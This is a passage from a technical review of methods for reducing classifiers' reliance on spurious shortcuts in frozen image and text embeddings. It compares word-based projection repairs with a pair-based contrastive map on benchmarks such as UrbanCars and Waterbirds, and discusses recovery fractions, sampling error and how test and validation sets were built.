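All the repairs lowered both worst-group and overall accuracy compared with no repair. The methods ranked differently in zero-shot classification, where FairerCLIP reached 58.06% on the worst group and SEMᵢ 61.29%, both above the plain head, while PRISM reached 1.61%.

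One cause is that the language model listed the wrong shortcuts. It can predict that country cars appear on country roads, but the dataset's builders pasted in the cows and hydrants, and ordinary text wouldn't suggest them. Replacing the language model's descriptions with correct ones raised PRISM's worst-group accuracy from 3.23% to 17.74%, still 21 points below the plain head, so correct descriptions aren't enough.

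Mertia and colleagues think the rest of the problem is overlap between the two shortcuts. In CLIP's text space, the background and object directions have a cosine similarity of 0.58. By the overlap formula, removing one leaves 1 − 0.58² = 66% of the other's squared length. The head can then rely more on what remains, so fixing one shortcut makes the other worse. In *WRING Out The Bias*, Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026) warn more generally that projecting out known concepts can strengthen shortcuts that nobody considered. They rotate the embeddings within the relevant subspace instead of deleting that subspace, which is meant to leave the relation to other concepts almost unchanged.

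Overlap explains what happens when a repair removes only one shortcut, but it explains the last two rows of the table less well. PRISM-mini projects out the whole span of its phrases, so if it has phrases for both shortcuts, it removes both text directions completely, whatever the angle between them. A more likely explanation is that the phrases also describe the class. "Urban background" and "urban car" share a word and much of their meaning, so a projection that removes the first will damage the second. Mertia and colleagues also mention this possibility, and the fall in overall accuracy supports it. The text directions may also not match the image directions.

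### Finding shortcuts from pairs of similar images

Their alternative uses which images the encoder places close together instead of words. On UrbanCars, two images with the same class and the same background have an average cosine similarity of 0.630. Changing only the background lowers this to 0.589, and changing only the class lowers it to 0.584. Changing the background, which is the shortcut here, therefore moves an embedding about as far as changing the class does.

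Two images from different classes that are unusually similar probably share a shortcut. Comparing the 986 most similar pairs with all 16.0 million pairs from different classes confirms this.

| What a pair from different classes shares | All pairs | Most similar pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither shortcut | 81.9% | 5.2% |
| Background only | 8.6% | 35.2% |
| Object only | 8.6% | 12.1% |
| Both | 0.9% | 47.6% |
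| Total sharing a shortcut | 18.1% | 94.8% |

The first column follows from arithmetic if each shortcut matches the class in 95% of images. A city car and a country car have the same background only when one image is aligned and the other is conflicting, which happens in 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of pairs. Each selected pair that shares a shortcut therefore contains a conflicting image, which the method finds without a shortcut label.

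The procedure is:

1. Embed all training images and scale each embedding to length 1.
2. Select every pair from different classes whose cosine similarity is above a threshold τ_push. Call this set 𝒫.
3. For each image, draw at random one image of the same class whose similarity to it is below a second threshold, τ_pull. Keep enough of these pairs to match the size of 𝒫, divided equally among the classes. Call this set 𝒬.
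4. Start with a square matrix W equal to the identity. Map each embedding to z = Wx/‖Wx‖, and write s_ij for the cosine similarity of a mapped pair.
5. Train W to minimise the sum of the two losses below. The encoder and the two sets of pairs stay fixed.
6. Freeze W and fit a linear head on the mapped embeddings.

The losses are

L_push = average over 𝒫 of max(0, s_ij − m_push)

L_pull = average over 𝒬 of max(0, m_pull − s_ij).

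The margin m_push is lower than τ_push, and m_pull is higher than τ_pull. If m_push is 0.5, a selected pair with similarity 0.8 has a loss of 0.3. Once training lowers the pair's similarity to 0.5, the pair has no further effect.

In the shop example, 𝒫 would pair a complaint about a soup with praise for a similar soup. Their embeddings differ mostly in sentiment, so pushing them apart stretches the sentiment direction. 𝒬 would sometimes pair praise for a soup with praise for a sofa, and pulling these together shrinks the topic direction. An invertible map gives a linear head no new boundaries, so apart from the effect of the rescaling to length 1, any gain comes from making training more likely to find a head that uses sentiment.

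### What the map gained

On UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy rose from 38.71% with the plain head to 81.18%, averaged over three runs, and overall accuracy reached 90.59%. Zero-shot classification with the mapped images gave the same worst-group average. The comparison didn't include a group-balanced head, so it's unclear how much of the gain a few hundred shortcut labels would have given.

Both losses are necessary. The next table shows worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars for each combination of the two. Its best result is slightly higher than the three-run average.

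| Losses | With margins | Without margins |
|---|---|---|
| Push only | 48.39% | 58.06% |
| Pull only | 6.45% | 61.29% |
| Both | 83.87% | 79.03% |

With margins, pulling alone is far worse than no repair. Most of the other images in an image's class are aligned, so most pairs in 𝒬 share both shortcuts, and this loss has no term that keeps the classes apart.

The improvement is smaller on datasets with a single shortcut. In BAR, the task is to identify the action in a photograph, and the shortcut is the place where that action usually happens. BFFHQ contains faces to be classified as young or old, with a demographic attribute as the shortcut. All scores below are worst-group accuracy with a linear head. The fourth column gives the best score among the word-based repairs that Mertia and colleagues tested with a linear head.

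| Dataset | Conflicting training images | Plain head | Best word-based repair | Pair-based map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAR | 1% | 70.42% | 81.69% (PRISM) | 83.10% |
| BAR | 5% | 78.87% | 83.10% (PRISM) | 84.51% |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 78.00% | 83.20% (PRISM) | 84.00% |
| BFFHQ | 1% | 82.80% | 84.80% (PRISM) | 86.67% |
| BFFHQ | 2% | 87.60% | 89.60% (PRISM) | 90.67% |
| BFFHQ | 5% | 92.00% | 92.80% (PRISM) | 95.87% |
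| Waterbirds | 5% | 73.67% | 70.64% (PRISM-mini) | 80.01% |

The map improved on the plain head in every row, by between 3 and 13 points. Its lead over PRISM is less certain, because the BAR scores are consistent with a worst group of 71 images, in which a lead of 1.41 points amounts to one image. On BFFHQ with 0.5% conflicting images, zero-shot classification with SEMᵢ reached 88.40%, slightly more than the map's 88.00% under the same rule. When a dataset has one familiar shortcut, a language model can often name it, which makes the word-based repairs competitive. On Waterbirds, however, all the word-based repairs with a linear head scored below the plain head.

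The map needs no text encoder, so it works with image-only encoders. It also tolerated uneven classes. When Mertia and colleagues resampled UrbanCars so that one class had nine times as many images as the other, worst-group accuracy with a linear head was still 80.60%.

### Better encoders leave less to repair

Mertia and colleagues repeated the UrbanCars experiment with two newer encoders, SigLIP (another image-text model) and DINOv3 (an image-only model). Each result comes from a single run.

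| Encoder | Plain head, worst group | With the map | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 38.71% | 83.87% | 45.16 points |
| SigLIP | 62.90% | 87.10% | 24.20 points |
| DINOv3 | 80.65% | 83.87% | 3.22 points |

The map's gain shrinks as the plain head improves. The scores are consistent with a worst group of 62 images, in which case the gain for DINOv3 is two images and could easily be chance. Replacing CLIP with DINOv3 raised the plain head's score by 42 points, almost as much as the map added on CLIP, so switching encoders is a sensible first step for anyone free to do so. For someone with a large stored index of CLIP embeddings, switching would mean encoding every image again, and applying the map takes much less compute.

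After the map is applied, the three encoders end up within about three points of each other. The remaining errors may come from images that are difficult for any encoder or from shortcuts that are still present, and three single runs aren't enough to tell which.

### When similar pairs are just difficult

The method assumes that the closest pairs from different classes share a shortcut, but they may be close for other reasons. In tissue images, an early tumour can look much like inflamed healthy tissue, which makes the diagnosis hard and puts the two images close together. Two lukewarm reviews can be nearly identical and still have opposite labels because the writers had different thresholds for a positive rating. An image with the wrong label will also lie close to many images of its true class.

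Pushing such pairs apart isn't always harmful, since a classifier has to separate hard cases too. But W may separate them by accidental details. It has about 590,000 weights, and on UrbanCars it learned from 986 pairs from different classes and a similar number from the same class. The margins limit how far each pair moves, but not which features W uses to move it. If the labels are wrong or arbitrary, there is no real difference for W to learn.

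Difficult pairs should make up more of the selection when conflicting examples are rare. If there are two equally common classes, one shortcut with two values, and a share ρ of conflicting examples, then 2ρ(1 − ρ) of the pairs from different classes have the same shortcut value. This is 9.5% when ρ is 5%, about 1% when ρ is 0.5%, and zero when there are no conflicting examples. With none, every selected pair is close for some other reason, and the method can't detect the shortcut. On BFFHQ the map still gained six points with 0.5% conflicting images, so a small share can be enough when the training set is large.

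The pull loss has a similar weakness. Two distant images of the same class may differ in a shortcut, or they may show different subtypes, like the gibbons and gorillas in Living-17. The contrastive adapter did worse than a plain adapter on that dataset. Pulling subtypes together can discard features that a head needs to recognise each of them.

Before training anything, a user can check the assumption by noting what the examples in each pair have in common, for about 50 selected pairs and 50 random pairs from different classes. On UrbanCars, about 47 of the selected pairs and 9 of the random ones would share a background or an object. If the selected pairs have nothing in common except that they are hard to classify, the map has no shortcut to remove. Examples that appear in many pairs are worth checking, because they are either mislabelled or conflicting, and conflicting examples are especially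 valuable.

The thresholds and margins also need tuning for each dataset, and choosing them by worst-group accuracy requires shortcut labels on the validation examples. Someone who looks at the pairs may notice that the similar ones share a background, and then knows what to label. A few hundred labels are enough to fit a group-balanced head and compare it with the map.

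## Checking how much accuracy the repair recovered

A score can rise after a repair because the head relies less on the shortcut, but also because the classifier is larger, the tuning was better, or the test group was small and the score rose by chance. The following procedure helps to distinguish these causes.

1. Fit the plain head first and keep it as the baseline. Give it the same embeddings, the same type of classifier and the same search over penalties as the repaired head.
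2. Fit a group-balanced head as a control. If the repair trains a module, also train that module with an ordinary contrastive loss, which accounted for about four fifths of SCISSOR's gain.
3. Measure accuracy in every group, including those where only one shortcut conflicts with the label and those where all of them do.
4. Measure accuracy on data with the training mix, and report any loss there.
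5. Repeat the training with several random seeds, and work out the sampling error of each score from the size of its test group.
6. Test the finished classifier once on data that someone else collected in another place or at another time.

### The recovery fraction

A gain of five points means more when six were available than when forty were. The recovery fraction takes this into account:

R = (repaired OOD accuracy − plain OOD accuracy) / (ceiling − plain OOD accuracy).

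The share of lost accuracy recovered is 0 if the repair left accuracy unchanged, 1 if it raised accuracy to the ceiling, and negative if it lowered accuracy. This share depends on the choice of ceiling.

In-distribution accuracy is the easier ceiling to obtain because it needs no shortcut labels, but it includes accuracy that comes from the shortcut. In the shop example, the topic-only rule scores 90% on the training mix and 50% on the balanced set, and a head that uses only the sentiment cue scores 80% on both. The sentiment-only head's recovery fraction is (80 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 75% with in-distribution accuracy as the ceiling and 100% with the group-balanced head as the ceiling, even though no repair of that embedding can do better than 80% in every group.

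The share of accuracy recovered can depend heavily on the score used as the ceiling. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) trained a network to tell cats from dogs in small photographs with four artificial shortcuts, such as a colour tint and a border. Ordinary training reached 99.2% accuracy on the training mix and 0% on the worst group. Training on images with randomised shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 71.3%. That is 72% of the way to the original in-distribution score, but a classifier using only the animals can reach just 73% or so, so nearly all the achievable accuracy had been recovered. In-distribution accuracy also fell to about 73%, which worst-group accuracy alone would not show.

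The group-balanced ceiling depends on how well someone fits the balanced head. On Waterbirds, Darbinyan and colleagues raised the accuracy of a frozen ResNet-50 from 60.2% to 81.7%. The recovery R is 95% if the ceiling is their own balanced head, at 82.9%, but 75% if it is the 88.7% that Kirichenko and colleagues got from a similar encoder. R can also exceed 100%, because a nonlinear module can beat a linear balanced head.

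For CURE, only the in-distribution ceiling is available. The gap below is the baseline's in-distribution accuracy minus its OOD accuracy.

| Data and encoder | Gap (points) | CURE's gain (points) | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, DistilBERT | 2.33 | 2.33 | 100% |
| IMDB, MPNet | 8.00 | 2.17 | 27% |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | 9.67 | 4.67 | 48% |
| Yelp, DistilBERT | 5.00 | 2.25 | 45% |
| Yelp, MPNet | 3.75 | 1.75 | 47% |
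| Yelp, RoBERTa | 4.50 | 2.25 | 50% |

DistilBERT gained about as much accuracy as MPNet, but its R was higher, at 100%, because it had a smaller gap to close. That gap of 2.33 points is 14 of 600 test reviews, and its standard error is about 2.2 points if both test sets have 600 reviews. R would have been 61% if the in-distribution score had been one standard error (1.5 points) higher, and about 280% if it had been 1.5 points lower. CURE also raised DistilBERT's in-distribution accuracy to 85.50%, so a gap of 1.5 points remained even though R was 100%.

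Adding up the gains and the gaps before dividing is more stable. By this measure, CURE closed 46% of the gap on IMDB and 47% on Yelp. Kocak and colleagues describe their baseline as a fine-tuned model, so these fractions may not apply to a plain head on frozen embeddings. Anyone who reports a recovery fraction should also give the accuracy points, and leave the fraction out when the gap is less than about twice its standard error.

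### Testing shortcuts separately and together

UrbanCars has two shortcuts, the background and an object, and *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) proposes four metrics for such data. The first is in-distribution accuracy, which weights each group by its share of the training data. The others are the drops from that score when only the background conflicts with the class, when only the object does, and when both do. Both conflict in just 0.25% of the training images, so a head that gets all of those wrong loses only a quarter of a point of in-distribution accuracy. Worst-group accuracy usually reflects only the images where both conflict, so it doesn't show the drop from either shortcut alone. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 scores 97.6% in distribution and drops by 15.3 points for the background, 11.2 for the object and 69.2 for both.

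The separate drops matter because removing one shortcut can lower a group's accuracy. Alavi proves that in a simple linear model, the score is the core feature's weight plus the weight of each shortcut that agrees with the label, minus the weight of each shortcut that conflicts with it. Suppose the weights are 3 for the core feature, 2 for the background shortcut and 4 for the object shortcut, and the head is correct when the total is positive.

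| Conflicts with the label | All features in use | Background removed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 9 | 7 |
| Background only | 5 | 7 |
| Object only | 1 | −1 |
| Both | −3 | −1 |

Removing the background raises the lowest total from −3 to −1, but it causes errors on images where only the object conflicts. Those images were classified correctly before because the background helped outweigh the misleading object.

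Alavi found the same pattern in bird photographs with two shortcuts, the background (land or water) and a watermark. Randomising the backgrounds during training raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on images where only the watermark conflicted with the label fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

The plain head could cope with either UrbanCars shortcut alone, but the per-shortcut scores that Mertia and colleagues also report don't show this directly, because they combine images where one shortcut conflicts with images where both do. The head scores 68.55% on the worst group with a conflicting background, or 85 of 124 images. A single UrbanCars test group has about 62 images, so this score must cover both kinds of conflict. In the worst class, the head got 24 of 62 right when both shortcuts conflicted, so it must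 have got at least 61 of 62 right when only the background did. By the same reasoning, it must have got at least 57 right when only the object did.

In the single run that scored 83.87% with the pair-based map, the classifier labeled at most 55 of 62 images correctly in at least one class when only the background conflicted. The map may therefore have lowered accuracy in that group while raising it where both shortcuts conflict. The published scores aren't enough to tell, but a table of accuracy for all eight groups would be.

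### Sampling error

The UrbanCars test set has 500 images and eight groups of nearly equal size. The published scores fit 62 images per group, or 496 in all: 38.71% is 24 out of 62, and 83.87% is 52 out of 62. If a group has n test images and the true accuracy is p, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For the plain head's worst group, the standard error is √(0.387 × 0.613 / 62), or 6.2 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 51%. The map's 81.18% has a standard error of 5 points. Its lead of 42 points is more than five times the standard error of the difference, far too large to be due to the chance selection of test images.

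The paper gives the plain head's overall accuracy as 81.18% in the main results but 83.87% in the supplement. Of 496 images, 416 correct gives 83.87%, while no whole number correct gives 81.18%. The reported 45.16-point gap between the plain head's overall and worst-group accuracy also requires 83.87%. The 81.18% may be an average over runs, or it may have been copied by mistake from the map's worst-group score, which is the same. If 83.87% is right, the map raised overall accuracy by 6.7 points rather than 9.4.

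Repeating the training with new seeds doesn't reduce this kind of error, because every run is tested on the same 62 images. The map's three runs classified 50, 50 and 51 of them correctly. The standard deviation of 0.93 points reflects only the variation between training runs, and a new set of 62 images could easily move the score by five points. Measuring how much the result depends on the test images requires more test data.

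Taking the minimum over groups biases worst-group accuracy downward. If a classifier were 85% accurate in all eight groups, the lowest of its eight measured accuracies would average about 78.5% with 62 images per group. The bias is larger for a good repair, which leaves the groups with similar accuracies, than for a plain head with one group far below the rest, so worst-group accuracy can understate a repair's gain.

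When two heads classify the same images, a paired comparison is more sensitive than comparing their overall accuracies. The tester counts the images that the repair corrects and those it causes to be misclassified, then calculates the probability that a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven. If the repair corrects two images and introduces no errors, the two-sided probability is 50%. With no new errors, the repair must correct at least six images for the probability to fall below 5%, a gain of nearly ten points in a group of 62. At 80% accuracy, the tester needs 400 images in each group to reduce the standard error to two points.

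### How the test set was built

Standard shortcut benchmarks reverse or remove a known link between shortcut and label. The tests of SCISSOR and CURE do not do this, so we can conclude less from their OOD scores.

Yang and colleagues cluster the embeddings, train on the label-skewed clusters and test on the balanced ones. The embeddings come from the encoder being tested, so each encoder can have a different test set, which makes comparing encoders unreliable. A repair and its baseline can still be tested on the same examples. A cluster can also be balanced because the encoder can't separate the labels there, which would make its examples harder for any head. But difficulty can't fully explain the accuracy gap between skewed and balanced test data, because training BERT on balanced clusters nearly closed it.

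More seriously, a test on balanced clusters leaves out the conflicting examples. Suppose food reviews form a mostly positive cluster, furniture reviews form a mostly negative one, and toy reviews are evenly split. The model would train on food and furniture reviews and be tested on toy reviews. The OOD set would then contain no negative food reviews, which SCISSOR is meant to help classify correctly.

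CURE's test has the same weakness. Kocak and colleagues train on reviews whose concepts predict the sentiment best and test on reviews whose concepts predict it least. A classifier could do worse on the test reviews because their subjects are unfamiliar, even if it never used the concept as a shortcut. Training a head on an equal number of balanced reviews and testing it on the same test reviews would show how much of the accuracy drop comes from the skewed training data.

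The concept labels are another source of error. GPT-4o's one-word labels can't cover everything in a film review that discusses plot, acting and humour together. These labels define the shortcut, train the network that removes it and select the test reviews, so a mistake in them affects both the repair and its test. The human check was too small to rule out many mistakes, since even ten good labels out of ten are compatible with only about 70% of all the labels being good.

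Such tests can show that a classifier performs better when a particular kind of cluster or concept stops predicting the label. But the training and test reviews come from the same collection, so the tests can't show how it performs when the customers, the writing style or the standard for a positive rating changes too.

New test data can also reveal shortcuts that nobody suspected. Li and colleagues noticed that many ImageNet training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark, while none of those in the validation set do. When they added a similar watermark to every validation image, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Testing only for background and texture shortcuts would have missed the watermark.

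No single benchmark can stand in for a new setting, either. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published results for 22 methods. Deep feature reweighting was the best of them on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. They propose measuring how much of a task's difficulty comes from the shortcut:

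K = log [P(correct labels | reweighted model) / P(correct labels | ordinary model)].

Both probabilities are for the worst test group, and the reweighted model is trained with more weight on small groups. A high K means discouraging the shortcut makes the correct labels much more likely. K is 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.15 for MultiNLI, where reweighting didn't help. MultiNLI also failed another check, which requires a benchmark to agree most with others that have a similar K. Gains on MultiNLI are therefore weak evidence that a repair removes shortcuts.

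Bell and colleagues advise users to compute K on their own data and rely on the benchmark whose K is closest. With a frozen encoder, computing K only requires training two heads, one plain and one reweighted.

### What the tuning data gave away

A method that trains without shortcut labels can still benefit from them if researchers use them to choose its settings. Alavi points out that JTT, deep feature reweighting and automatic feature reweighting all use validation data with group labels.

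A balanced validation set can help even without such labels. In UrbanCars, both shortcuts conflict with the class in about 20 of the 8,000 training images. The validation set is balanced, so both conflict in about 125 of its 500 images, roughly six times as many as in the whole training set. Choosing settings by overall accuracy on those 500 images therefore favours a head that ignores the shortcuts, while validating on data with the training mix would favour one that uses them.

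JTT shows how much can depend on this choice. It trains a first model briefly, then trains a second one with extra weight on the first model's mistakes. The table gives the drop from in-distribution accuracy on UrbanCars, depending on how long the first model was trained.

| First model | Background conflicts | Object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
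| 1 epoch | 8.1 | 13.3 | 37.6 |
| 2 epochs | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| 40 epochs | 15.8 | 10.7 | 69.3 |

JTT nearly halves the largest drop with one epoch but doesn't reduce it with 40, a value that suits Waterbirds. The entire 32-point gain therefore depends on the number of epochs, and a user would need conflicting validation examples to find the right one. Going from one epoch to two also changes which shortcut the second model relies on more heavily than an ordinarily trained model does.

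Mertia and colleagues tuned two thresholds and two margins for each dataset on a validation split, and also tuned the competing repairs. For the plain head, they used a standard logistic regression with no further tuning. A better penalty might have raised the plain head's 38.71%, since the penalty alone made a five-point difference for Kirichenko and colleagues on Waterbirds, but it is unlikely to explain a 42-point lead.

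The fairest comparison gives every method, including the plain head, the same validation examples and a similar number of tuning trials. The report should state whether those examples included conflicting ones, whether they had group labels, and which score was used to choose the settings. Bell and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which ordinary training was surprisingly robust when tuned well enough.

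### Independent reruns

Results for the simplest repairs have replicated well. Alavi reran several methods with one optimiser, three seeds and the last training epoch. Deep feature reweighting reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.2% on Waterbirds and 89.9% on CelebA, close to the originally reported 92.9% and 88.3%. ShortcutProbe reached 82.4% on CelebA, against 83.4% in its own paper, and 88.5% on UrbanCars, where ordinary training got 20.0%. But it didn't help on Spawrious, a set of generated dog images with misleading backgrounds. It scored 55.1% on one version, the same as ordinary training, and 32.7% on a harder one, where ordinary training scored 34.1%. In all these tests, the encoder had first been trained on the biased data.

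The word-based repairs have given less consistent results. In zero-shot classification on Waterbirds, Mertia and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 67.9% for PRISM, close to Guimard and colleagues' result and again far below the one in PRISM's own paper. The two reruns aren't fully independent, because Mertia and colleagues used Guimard and colleagues' code for this comparison.

### Comparing a frozen repair with fine-tuning

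A comparison between fine-tuning and a balanced head is fair when both use the same examples, group labels and validation data. Kirichenko and colleagues came closest to this in a control experiment with a purely pretrained encoder, where fine-tuning clearly beat the balanced head only on CelebA.

Alavi's experiments include two more comparisons, in which the head or the whole network trains on the same edited images with randomised shortcuts.

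| Encoder | Ordinary training | New head only | Whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on ImageNet, then trained on biased bird photographs | 66.5% | 95.7% | 98.2% |
| Trained from scratch on biased cat and dog photographs | 0.0% | 19.0% | 71.3% |

With the whole network's score as the ceiling, the new head recovered 92% of the lost worst-group accuracy for the birds and 27% for the cats and dogs. The bird network was pretrained and already represented birds well. The cat-and-dog network had learned only from images in which four shortcuts each matched the label 95% of the time, and Alavi concludes that it never learned to represent the animals. A frozen encoder that someone else pretrained should usually resemble the bird network.

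Fine-tuning on ordinary data can also strengthen a shortcut. Li and colleagues tested SWAG, an image encoder pretrained on 3.6 billion images, both frozen with a linear head and fine-tuned on ImageNet. Fine-tuning raised ordinary accuracy from 85.7% to 88.5% and reduced the overall accuracy loss caused by the watermark from 4.9 points to 3.1. But the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 18 points after fine-tuning, compared with 8 with the frozen encoder, which suggests a stronger link between watermark and carton. That difference is only five images, because ImageNet has 50 validation images per class. The average probability of "carton" over all 50,000 validation images also suggests a stronger link. The watermark raised it by 0.35 percentage points after fine-tuning and by 0.19 with the frozen encoder.

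None of these comparisons includes an eraser, a pair-based map or a module such as CURE's. To test one of these repairs, a user could fine-tune the same encoder on the same examples and compare its score for each group with those of the plain head, the balanced head and the repair. If the repair's scores are within sampling error of the fine-tuned encoder's, the user can keep the stored embeddings.
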